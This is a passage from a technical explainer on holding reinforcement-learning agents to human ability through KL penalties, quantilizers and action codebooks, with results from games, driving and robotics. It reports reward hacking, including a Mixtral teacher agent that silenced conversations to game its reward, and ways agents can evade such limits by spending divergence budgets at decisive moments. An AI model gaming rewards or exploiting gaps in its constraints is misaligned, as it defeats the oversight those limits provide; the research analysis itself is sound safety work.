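where p is how often people take it. For the fast and accurate actions, with p = 2%, this is 3.9b. For an action that people take once in a million decisions, it is 13.8b. That action is 20,000 times rarer but only about 3.5 times as expensive, so a large reward can buy almost anything that the human policy considers possible.

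The agent can never take an action that has a human probability of exactly zero, because the penalty would be infinite. But trained models usually convert scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every action at least a tiny probability. For actions that don't appear in the records, that probability depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

A designer can set the probability of unlikely actions to exactly zero by cutting them off. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues let the agent choose only among up to 30 likely actions from the human policy. In the speed and accuracy example, a 5% cut-off would rule out fast and accurate actions, however valuable they were. It would also stop the agent from doing something that people manage 2% of the time.

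Jacob and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the algorithm they use in Diplomacy. In the long run, the divergence can't exceed D/b, where D is an upper bound on the possible reward. Imitating people incurs no penalty, so an agent would do better to imitate them than to incur a penalty larger than the reward it could gain. At b = 0.25 in the example, the bound is 4 nats, which excludes nothing, since even an agent that is always fast and accurate is only 3.9 nats from the human policy. At b = 1 the bound is 1 nat, about fifty times the actual divergence. Designers will therefore learn more from measuring the trained agent than from the bound.

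### A fixed distribution of actions

A human policy gives actions different probabilities in different situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, Maree and Omlin (2022) instead pulled the agent towards the same distribution of actions in every situation, which they set by hand without using human records. On a six-by-six grid, the agent's target was to turn left 0% of the time, go straight 60% and turn right 40%. When its destination was on the left, it got there by making a series of right turns.

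Maree and Omlin chose a fixed target because it is simple to write down and non-experts can understand it. They wanted to give agents a recognisable character, such as a preference for right turns, and the fixed target did this in their small test. Their penalty is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the target, so giving probability to an action adds only a finite penalty, even if its target is zero.

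A fixed target is a poor limit on ability, because what counts as superhuman depends on the situation. Suppose people act fast 70% of the time in simple situations and 10% of the time in complicated ones, and both are equally common, so the average is 40%. An agent that acts fast 40% of the time everywhere matches a fixed target of 40%, but it acts fast four times as often as people do in complicated situations. Its divergence from a human policy that takes the situation into account is 0.31 nats in complicated situations and 0.19 nats in simple ones.

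AlphaStar's action caps had the same gap, because they were no stricter in battles than in the rest of the game.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetrical. The version used so far, KL(π‖τ), averages over the agent's actions, so it measures how surprising the agent's behaviour would be to someone who expected a human. The opposite version averages over human actions:

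KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · ln(τ(a) / π(a))

The human-to-agent KL divergence measures how surprising human behaviour would be to someone who expected the agent's behaviour. Machine-learning papers usually call this direction forward KL and the agent-to-human direction reverse KL.

The agent-to-human direction penalises inhuman actions more directly. ln(π(a)/τ(a)) is large for an action that people hardly ever take, and the penalty grows as the agent takes it more often. In the human-to-agent direction, the same action has almost no weight, because τ(a) is close to zero. The penalty is only indirect, since giving probability to that action leaves less for the actions people do take. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), which compares the two directions for training language models, describes the human-to-agent direction as much softer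 for this reason. The reference policy in that paper is a filtered copy of the model's own policy, not a human one.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy for the human-to-agent direction:

π(a) = τ(a) · b / (Z* − r(a))

where Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table applies both solutions to an action that earns a reward of 1 when all others earn nothing. In one case people take it 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, and in the other they never take it. The figures are the agent's share of that action.

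| b | People 2%, agent-to-human | People 2%, human-to-agent | People never, agent-to-human | People never, human-to-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 52% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 76% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The last two columns differ most. If people never take the action, an agent with the agent-to-human penalty never takes it either, but an agent with the human-to-agent penalty and b below 1 takes it with probability 1 − b. The human-to-agent penalty depends only on how much the agent reduces the share of human actions, so it is the same whether the replacement action is slightly odd or physically impossible for a person.

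The one advantage of the human-to-agent direction, visible at b = 0.1, is that the agent can never completely stop doing anything people do, because the penalty would become infinite. In the speed and accuracy example, the agent with human totals has an infinite human-to-agent divergence because it never acts fast and inaccurately or slowly and accurately, which together make up 76% of human actions.

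The agent-to-human penalty allows an agent to specialise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this direction penalises a model only where it places probability, so the model can concentrate on one common option and ignore the others. An agent that is always slow and accurate has a divergence of 0.97 nats, because people do this 38% of the time. It would never make a mistake, yet it would receive a smaller penalty than the agent with human totals.

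Cornelisse and colleagues use the human-to-agent direction for their cars. The penalty keeps ordinary human driving among the agent's likely behaviours, but manoeuvres that no person would attempt are discouraged only because they take probability away from ordinary driving. The simulator separately rules out some impossible movements by limiting acceleration and sideways motion.

Jacob and colleagues use both directions. In Diplomacy, their penalty runs from agent to human. In chess and Go, they use the type of search found in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, with a human policy as its starting point. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that this type of search approximately solves a problem with a built-in penalty, which here runs from human to agent. Jacob and colleagues didn't find the exact form critical for their purposes. But they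 wanted strong play that predicts human moves, and their Diplomacy agent could only choose among likely human actions, which removes much of the difference between the directions.

Results from language models don't settle which direction works better either. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration* got better results with the human-to-agent type, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with the agent-to-human type on mathematics. Both papers measured how well models learned. For limiting an agent to human ability, the agent-to-human direction is safer because it penalizes the agent more for actions that are rarer among people.

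### Records pooled over many people

Most human policies learn from the records of many people at once, which can bring the conjunction problem back. Tirumala and colleagues work out what happens when one model has to stand in for several policies. They study policies for different tasks, but the mathematics also applies to different people. The best single model is a mixture,

τ(a | x) = Σ p(i | x) · τᵢ(a | x)

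where τᵢ is person i's policy, x is everything the model can see, and p(i | x) is the probability that person i produced it.

Suppose half the records come from Ana, who is quick, and half from Ben, who is accurate. Ana dodges 80% of attacks and Ben 10%. When they then shoot at a distant target, Ana hits it 20% of the time and Ben 90%. Ana therefore both dodges and hits 16% of the time and Ben 9%, an average of 12.5%.

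If the model's input is only the current situation, it can't distinguish Ana's games from Ben's. It assigns a 45% chance to dodging and a 55% chance to hitting, which gives a 25% chance of doing both. This is twice the true figure and higher than either player's. An agent can therefore dodge with Ana's speed and shoot with Ben's accuracy a second later, and each action looks ordinary on its own.

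A model that remembers earlier events can correct this. After a successful dodge, the probability that the player is Ana is 8/9, so the chance of a hit falls to 28% and the chance of both a dodge and a hit is again 12.5%. But the memory has to cover enough of the game to identify the player, and many human policies have little or no memory. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policies on pairs of one observation and one action, with nothing to indicate who was driving.

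With a perfect memory, the penalty comes close to requiring that one real person match the agent. If the records cover 1,000 people equally, an agent that copies one of them exactly has a total agent-to-human divergence of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long it plays. An agent that keeps switching between people keeps adding to its penalty. The agent can still choose to copy the most capable of the 1,000, so the reference human would be the best person for the task.

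Pooling can also remove mistakes. Maia, a chess program trained to imitate players on the website Lichess, has separate models for players of different strength. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest of these models seem to play better than the people they imitate if they mostly choose the most likely move. They attribute this to "averaging away" individual players' mistakes. For example, if every player blunders in 30% of positions but in different ones, 70% of players find the good move in each position. An agent that always picks the most common move never blunders, although every player in the group does, and its penalty is only 0.36 nats per move.

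Averaging doesn't make every model trained on pooled human data superhuman. The strongest of the Maia chess models that Jacob and colleagues examined imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 and is clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games. Stronger players plan further ahead, and imitation alone doesn't reproduce that planning well.

The usual response to the mixture problem is to condition the human policy on a skill level or an individual. Maia conditions on skill level, using about 10 million games for each band of 100 rating points. This keeps an agent trained on weak players' records from drawing on a master's moves, but players with the same rating can have different strengths. One may be good at attacking and another at endgames. Among people grouped by overall results, those who are better at one skill tend to be worse at another, as with decathletes who have equal totals.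 An agent trained on a single rating band could therefore attack like one player and play endgames like another.

Basing the human policy on an individual solves that problem but leaves much less data. Half an hour of records made a difference for Cornelisse and colleagues, but theirs came from 200 separate traffic scenes, and half an hour with one driver would probably cover fewer kinds of situation. A designer could instead train the model on everyone's records and label each record with the person who produced it. The model would learn common habits from the whole group and personal ones from each individual. While the agent trains, the identity given to the model has to stay the same throughout each task, or the agent could again switch from Ana to Ben.

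### What the records have to contain

The penalty can limit a quality only if the quality appears in the records and the human policy receives the information needed to recognise it. Tirumala and colleagues deliberately withhold some information from their reference policies. For instance, a model of how a simulated robot walks may receive information about the robot's joints but not its destination, so it averages over destinations and learns movements useful for any of them. This helps with reusing skills, but a penalty meant to hold an agent to human ability can't limit qualities that depend on the withheld information.

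Reaction time is an example. A driver who sees brake lights ahead might need half a second to respond. A snapshot with the lights on doesn't show whether they came on 50 milliseconds ago or two seconds ago, so a model that receives only the snapshot learns how often people are braking when the car in front is braking. An agent that brakes instantly then looks normal. If the model also receives the previous few seconds, it can learn that people almost never respond within the first 50 milliseconds.

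Capturing fatigue requires much longer records than nine-second clips, which can't show how driving changes over eight hours. The observations that Cornelisse and colleagues use also don't include how long the driver has been at the wheel. Evaluations can leave out time pressure too. When Jacob and colleagues measured how well their chess agents predict human moves, they excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so their accuracy figures don't cover play when people have to rush.

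Recording fatigue may still not be enough to make an agent tire. Suppose that people make an error in 2% of decisions in the first hour and 10% in the eighth, and that the human policy is conditioned on the hour. In the eighth hour, an agent that still errs only 2% of the time has a divergence of 0.05 nats per decision, and one that never errs has a divergence of 0.11. Avoiding a common mistake adds little divergence because the agent only has to do what people already do 90% of the time. If each error reduces reward by 1 and b is 0.25, the agent's error rate under the formula is about 0.2% in the eighth hour, a fiftieth of the human rate. Such small divergences would add up to something clearly inhuman only over many decisions.

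## What human-regularised agents did in tests

Researchers usually report how closely human-regularised agents resemble people and how well they perform, but rarely check whether an agent combines qualities in a way no person does. The evidence on that point is therefore mostly indirect. In board games, a driving simulator and tasks for a simulated hand, staying close to human behaviour made agents look more human but didn't reliably limit them to human ability.

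### Chess, Go and Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues combined their look-ahead search with three of the Maia models for chess, and with a model they had trained on about 73,000 professional games for Go. One setting controls how strongly the search favours moves with a high probability under the human policy. The table shows how often each program's top-ranked move matched the one the human player made.

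| Players | Human policy alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest pull towards human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

At the best settings, search made the programs slightly better at predicting people and much stronger at playing. At some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the human policy without search and still predicted human moves better than it did.

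In chess ratings, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the strongest of these Maia models is hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates, so adding search could bring it up to their level or beyond. They didn't test either program against people. The lead may also be smaller against Maia at its best, because both programs chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities in these games, and Maia sometimes played moves to which it had given a low probability.

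Prediction rates can't answer the question either. Avoiding one blunder in a 40-move game changes an agent's agreement with the human player by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it may decide the game. The rates also average over every kind of position, so an agent could play openings like a 1900-rated player and endgames like a master with little effect on the overall rate.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Jacob and colleagues also found that search greatly improved the score and predicted human moves at least as well as the human policy did. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tracks the KL divergence of Hanabi agents from the human policy during training. Agents trained with no penalty or a very small one ended up much further from the human policy than those with heavier penalties, whose divergence rose briefly at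 the start and then fell.

The penalty therefore works as intended on average. But an agent that copies people in 99 of every 100 decisions, and in the other takes an action that people take once in 150 times, has an average divergence of only 0.05 nats. That low average is not very reassuring if the unusual decision comes in a decisive battle, as AlphaStar's bursts did.

### Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues had each of their Diplomacy agents play 700 games against six copies of the human policy. An agent no better than its opponents would average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. With a penalty coefficient b of 0.1, the agent scored roughly 20%, 1.4 times that average, and predicted people's orders about as well as the human policy did. With b = 0.001, it predicted people less well, but it still beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy.

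A mild penalty for departing from human play made the agent stronger. Diplomacy players depend on one another's support, and agents that practise only against copies of themselves develop conventions that people don't share. One such agent, DORA, matched only 29.1% of human orders. It plays very well among copies of itself but poorly with anyone else. Resembling people is an advantage in a game like this, so a designer can't assume that making an agent more human makes it less able.

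In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into training as well as play. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some of which stay very close to the human policy while others pursue reward more freely. It chooses its own moves under a low penalty, so the human data mainly help it anticipate people and only loosely restrict its own play.

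Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament in which players could not exchange messages. In each game, one bot played six anonymous humans from a pool of 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. The players knew there was a bot in every game, according to a team member's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo rating.

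Diplodocus stayed close to human play but clearly performed above the typical human level. It is less certain that it was better than the best person. Another participant ranked between its two versions on Elo, and the people played only about 19 games each on average, so luck could have affected the results a lot in a seven-player game. Cicero, a later Meta agent that negotiates in writing, averaged more than twice the human players' score over 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

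Neither result shows which combination of qualities won the games. Diplodocus may plan and predict rivals no better than an expert, but do both on every turn without a lapse. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to build an agent that plays well with people, so they had no reason to test for this.

### Simulated driving

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their cars for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a penalty weight of 0.075. They varied how much recorded driving the human policy learned from, then tested the cars in 10,000 new traffic scenes. In the results below, the agent controls one car and all other road users repeat their recorded movements.

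| Human driving data | Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road | Any collision | Collision the agent caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut the agent's at-fault collisions by two thirds. Increasing the data to 30 hours made no clear difference to these collisions, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

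The regularised cars were far more capable than the human policy used to regularise them, which completed only 37% of the scenes safely with half an hour of data. But they weren't safer than actual people. When the researchers replayed the recorded drivers' movements exactly, the collision rate was 0.0%. This comparison favours the drivers, because the surrounding traffic had reacted to them and can't react to a simulated car.

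The cars trained without human data are a useful test of capping each dimension separately. No car in the simulator could move more than 3.5 metres in a tenth of a second (126 km/h), turn more than 30 degrees in that time, or accelerate or brake by more than 8 metres per second each second. Cornelisse and colleagues chose the ranges for movement and turning to cover nearly everything in the recorded driving. The cars trained without human data obeyed all these limits but still drove very fast, swerved around other vehicles and went through narrow gaps.

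The unregularised cars reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while the regularised cars took 64 steps under the same caps. The regularised cars also kept larger distances and gave way at intersections. Their average error along the route, compared with the recorded driver's position at the same moment, was 5.6 metres instead of 13.3, and their sideways error was 1.3 metres instead of 2.4. The regularisation penalty therefore limited a combination of speed, swerving and small gaps that the caps had allowed. Cornelisse and colleagues say it only partly corrected the cars' haste.

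Collisions also became less severe. The share of collisions that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, and the average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second. However, the published figures for the unregularised cars are inconsistent. The shares of collisions above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply an average of at least 2.56 metres per second, so the shares and the averages probably cover different sets of collisions.

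In the 200 scenes where the recorded driver's path crossed the most other paths, the regularised cars did less well. The best versions caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, about the same as the model trained purely on imitation (2.7%) and lower than the unregularised cars (4.9%).

Cornelisse and colleagues also scored realism with a standard benchmark, which compares simulated traffic with recordings. The unregularised cars scored 0.680. Adding half an hour of human data raised the score to 0.725, but more data didn't help. The imitation model scored highest, at 0.755, despite driving worse, so a high realism score doesn't imply human competence.

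The benchmark could also miss an impossible combination of behaviours, because it merges nine separate measures, including speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. Suppose people follow closely in slow traffic and leave long gaps on fast roads. A car that did the opposite could still match the human spread of speeds and of gaps, and score well on both measures, even though nobody could safely drive that way.

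### Choosing among human movements

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) restricted the actions an agent could choose instead of penalising inhuman ones. They used a simulated hand with four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. People had demonstrated each task 25 times by remote control.

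A neural network first compresses every sequence of human actions, up to nine actions long in the main results, into an entry in a small codebook. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning which entry to select in each situation. A decoder turns the selected entry into a sequence of movements suited to the hand's current position. The agent carries out the whole sequence before choosing again.

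This limits combinations within a sequence, because its movements come, at least approximately, from one human demonstration. But the agent can still join sequences from different demonstrations, so the conjunction problem can recur there. For example, if one person reached quickly and another gripped precisely, the agent could learn to do both.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three standard training algorithms, IQL, SAC and RLPD. They measured how closely the hand's path followed human paths, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is as close as people's paths are to one another. They also showed 19 judges pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and asked which showed the person. The table gives averages over the four tasks, before and after adding the codebook.

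| Algorithm | Similarity to human paths | Success rate | Judges chose the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.21 → 0.63 | 14% → 39% | 13% → 32% |
| SAC | −0.49 → 0.56 | 19% → 28% | 19% → 34% |
| RLPD | 0.10 → 0.56 | 68% → 52% | 24% → 39% |

The codebook made all three agents more human-like and helped the two weaker ones succeed more often. The strongest succeeded less often, mainly at hammering, where its success rate fell from 100% to 56%. On the door task its success rate fell only from 96% to 93%, and it stopped using a strange technique in which it pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling the door, never gripping the handle properly.

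We would expect a limit that removes inhuman methods to reduce performance, but the loss could equally come from having only 25 demonstrations to choose from. The published comparison is between agents and omits people's success rates, so we can't tell from it whether any of the hands was more capable than a person.

If the judges couldn't tell the difference, they would have chosen the agent half the time. Each agent appeared in 76 comparisons, so the best agent's 39% has a margin of error of about 11 points. In another test, where the judges could also be shown two agents, they preferred this agent in 71% of its comparisons and the real person in 74%.

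In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) added a finer codebook below the original one. With RLPD, this raised similarity to human paths from 0.56 to 0.62 and the success rate from 52% to 61%, still short of the 68% achieved without any codebook. Their 22 judges mistook the agent for the person 43% of the time.

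### What different measures of human-likeness detect

Measures can give conflicting results, as the speed and accuracy example from the previous section shows. In that example, people are both fast and accurate in only 2% of actions. The next table gives scores for an exact copy of those people and for two inhuman agents. The first inhuman agent matches people's overall rates of fast actions and of accurate actions, but it is always accurate when fast and never accurate when slow. The second is always slow and accurate.

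| Measure | Exact copy | Human totals, impossible combination | Always slow and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall speed and accuracy | None | None | Large |
| Chance of choosing the same action as a person | 34% | 14% | 38% |
| Average log-probability under the human policy | −1.15 | −2.47 | −0.97 |
| KL divergence from the human policy | 0 | 1.80 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier after one action | 50% | 88% | 81% |

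Comparing the totals misses the impossible combination. Agreement with people detects it, but ranks the agent that never makes a mistake above an exact copy of people. The average log-probability of the agent's actions under the human policy does the same.

*mini-psych-agent* (2026), which tests language-model agents on 25 psychological tasks, points out that a score based on log-probability rises when an agent becomes more like people, but also when it simply chooses more consistently. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is zero only if the agent varies its choices as people do. Calculating it requires the agent's probabilities for each action, which some companies don't provide for their models.

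Distances between whole sets of movements miss other kinds of differences. One of Guo and colleagues' measures, the Wasserstein distance, compares the collection of actions an agent takes with the collection people take, regardless of order. When the RLPD agent controlling the hand chose single actions instead of sequences of nine, its score for actions stayed at 0.70, although its success rate was 25% instead of 52%.

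The path measure, dynamic time warping, keeps the points on a path in order but stretches or compresses their timing to find the best match. This is sensible when people work at different speeds, but it is a serious gap when the aim is to limit an agent, because a hand that followed a careful human path at five times human speed could score almost as well as a person.

Judges don't need a list of dimensions, so they can notice oddities that nobody thought to measure, such as the hand that pushed the door handle with its back. But they see only a short clip, so they can't tell that an agent never tires or receives information that a person wouldn't have. They also rate real people as less than fully human-like. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, cite an experiment with the fighting game *Street Fighter IV* in which the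 most human-like person scored 0.67 out of 1, barely ahead of a trained agent at 0.64.

A classifier can combine many features over long stretches of behaviour. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained one to tell people from bots in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based game in which each player commands up to four soldiers. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of players labelled human who are human with the share of humans the classifier labels correctly. A perfect score is 1.

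| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| 20 summary figures per match (earlier study) | 0.58 |
| Maps only, over up to 250 game states | 0.59 |
| Numerical features over up to 250 game states | 0.88 |
| Maps and numerical features together | 0.92 |

Match summaries probably hide the order and combination of events that distinguish a bot from a human. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the earlier one used another type of model and trained it on only 800 matches. The score of 0.92 also overstates the classifier's performance, because it averages the results for humans and bots, and 96% of the matches were between two bots, which makes bots easy to label correctly. The published figures for humans alone give an F1 of about 0.84.

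A bot can be recognisable without being superhuman. In one match, a bot with two soldiers left shot through one of them to kill the last enemy and win, which people rarely do. A classifier could use that shot as evidence of a bot, though any player can shoot an ally. To detect superhuman ability, a designer would have to check whether a person could produce the combinations the classifier relies on. These bots were hand-programmed, so the results don't show how easily a classifier would recognise a human-regularised agent.

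### Hand-written limits compared with human data

Designers can also program human weaknesses into an agent directly, instead of having it learn from people. Świechowski and Ślęzak survey such limits, including imperfect hearing, gradual forgetting and restricted attention. One agent they describe responds after a delay, makes random errors in its actions, gets tired, and becomes confused when many enemies suddenly surround it.

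Rules like these don't need records of human play, so they can cover qualities that short recordings miss, such as fatigue. A rule also applies however much reward the agent could gain by breaking it, whereas an agent under a KL penalty can still behave unlike a human when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

A designer has to think of each limit and choose its size. Separate rules can also fail to solve the conjunction problem. For example, an agent may have a human delay and a human error rate but still give equally good orders to ten units at once. The confusion rule handles this better because it weakens the agent in crowded fights, where inhuman control helps most. AlphaStar's original caps did not include a similar rule.

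Hand-written limits can also make an agent seem too incompetent to be human. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that bots often become this weak without their precise calculations. Adding errors removes an inhuman strength but doesn't supply the judgement that people use instead. Human data can supply some of it. For example, the regularised cars began to yield at intersections. Cornelisse and colleagues contrast this approach with GIGAFLOW, an earlier driving agent whose designers tuned nine reward terms to get naturalistic driving.

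The two approaches work together. Besides its separate caps, the driving simulator limits sideways movement to about 84% of forward movement in each step, so a stationary car can't slide sideways. This joint limit is easy to write by hand because the geometry of steering is well understood. Nobody has an equally simple formula for how closely people follow other cars at different speeds, or for when they give way, so the designers relied on recorded driving for those combinations.

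Guo and colleagues suggest that learned sequences could also replace artificial delays in real-time strategy games, since an agent that commits to human-like sequences has fewer chances to act at an inhuman rate. Their experiments cover only the four hand tasks. In a strategy game, the sequences would have to keep human timing between actions and include camera movements between parts of the map. Otherwise the agent could carry out several human sequences faster, or in more places at once, than a person could.

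## When every step is human but the whole run is not

A human-regularised agent incurs its penalty one decision at a time, but some human limits only show over many decisions. Suppose that a strong chess player finds the best move 60% of the time, and that an agent finds it on all 40 moves of a game. No single move is unusual, since the agent plays what the player would most likely have played. Each move adds only

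ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.51 nats

to the agent's KL divergence from the player. If her moves are independent, the chance that she finds the best move 40 times in a row is

0.6^40 ≈ 1 in 750 million

This is the conjunction problem with moves in place of dimensions, and the result again depends on how the successes are distributed, here across games and positions. If the player has good days and bad days, perfect games are far more common. For example, if she finds the best move 80% of the time in half of her games and 40% of the time in the rest, her average is still 60%, but she plays a perfect game about once in 15,000. If her success depends on the position instead, perfect games are rarer. With 20 easy positions (95%) and 20 hard ones (25%), her average is again 60%, but she plays a perfect game about once in 3 trillion.

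### A budget for the whole run

A designer can limit the total divergence of a run instead of the average per step. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that when a model picks its actions one after another, the total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The total for the perfect game is 20.4 nats, and e^20.4 is about 750 million.

A budget of 5 nats per game rules out the perfect game. An agent that spreads this budget evenly can find the best move about 83% of the time, or 33 times per game on average. The player does that well in about one game in 490. The agent could also play nine decisive moves perfectly, using 4.6 nats, and imitate the player on the other 31. The budget limits how much the agent departs from human play, but not when it does so, so the agent can save the budget for critical moments, as AlphaStar seemed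 to do with its allowance of actions.

Whole runs are also much harder to estimate than single steps. Even if each move is classed only as "best" or "not best", a 40-move game has about a trillion possible sequences, so no collection of records is large enough to show how often people produce each one. The designer has to multiply a model's probabilities for each move, and small errors compound. If the player finds the best move 65% of the time and the model estimates 60%, she plays a perfect game about once in 30 million games, about 25 times as often as the model predicts.

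### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal to limit how much more often than people an agent can take any action. Jessica Taylor developed the idea, called a quantilizer, at the institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by expected reward, keeps the top share q of the human distribution, and picks at random from what remains. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of human behaviour.

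As Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. If D(a) is the human probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's, and c(a) is the harm the action does, which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected harm is at most 10 times that of imitating people if q = 0.1, and at most 100 times if q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the designer left the harm out of the reward. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

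The bound also limits how often an agent takes actions that combine several strengths. In the earlier example, where 2% of human actions are both fast and accurate, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes such actions 20% of the time. The agent with a KL penalty and b = 0.25 took them 53% of the time, and a larger reward would have raised that further.

The bound is useful only if people rarely do the harmful thing, and it assumes that the effects the reward omits can't be arbitrarily good. Carey proves that without this limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because the human average could include very harmful actions balanced by very beneficial ones, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones.

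The guarantee also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. The agent that plays a perfect game is a quantilizer with q = 0.6 on every move, because the best move accounts for the top 60% of the player's choices. On a single move, the agent is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as likely as the player to make any given choice. Over 40 moves, that factor grows to (1/0.6)^40, which is again about 750 million. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

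The designer could instead apply the method to whole games and have the agent pick from the best 1% of the player's games. If the player has a 60% chance of finding the best move on each turn, independent of her other turns, each of those games contains at least 31 best moves out of 40. The agent would play like the player at her best, and no type of game would become more than 100 times as common as it is for her.

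Carey tried an approximate version on three tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and Atari pinball. Each task had a deliberately faulty reward. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise that reward fell over. Carey ranked recorded human runs by the faulty reward and trained imitators on the top ones. These quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on the true objective in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

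Selecting only the best recorded runs also leaves few examples. Carey had about 3,800 runs for the hopping robot, so the top 1% contains about 38. Replying to a reader of a newsletter post by Forethought, a research organisation, one of the post's writers said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Errors in the model of people

A quantilizer and a KL penalty both need a human distribution, but in practice the designer only has a model of one. Cohen and colleagues show why a small divergence from the model doesn't ensure a small divergence from people. Suppose that people never take some action, the model gives it a 1% chance, and the agent takes it 1% of the time. On this action the agent matches the model exactly, but its divergence from people is infinite. Training on records of human behaviour only ensures that the model rarely gives a low probability to what people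 do, so it can still give some probability to actions that people would never take.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human records. It starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then adjusts the weights to fit the records. For every program that behaves like a person throughout, a longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues maximum reward. The records can't count against the longer program, because the event isn't in them. If the program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight, and an agent that follows it has a total divergence of at most

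Δ · ln 2

With 100 extra bits, the total is 69 nats, whether the agent acts for an hour or ten years. Adding more human records hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

No real system can run this imitator, and the theorem also assumes an agent that can find a policy earning nearly the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. A second copy of Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an unmodified Mixtral served as the reference policy. The KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats.

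The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and so mutual silence reliably earned half the maximum reward. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and staying silent then used very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agent fell silent less consistently. Another language model, judging pairs of transcripts, chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and over the 10-nat agent in 85%.

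With a budget of 10 nats, the agent's behaviour shouldn't be much rarer than one human conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data stays silent with a student who is trying to talk. The model probably gave silence too high a probability because it is such a simple pattern.

In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the share of silent replies was at least as large, even though the average divergence per word fell. This makes average divergence a less reliable safeguard for a designer who limits an agent to human ability. The agent may diverge from the human policy once to enter a situation where that policy is badly wrong, and then do inhuman things that are likely under that policy.

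The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of them. If one model gives an action 2% and another gives it 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model of the person, the agent's divergence from the person can't exceed its divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the imitator because they had no practical way to compute it, and they warn that an agent might need human help for a long time.

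### Errors in the reward

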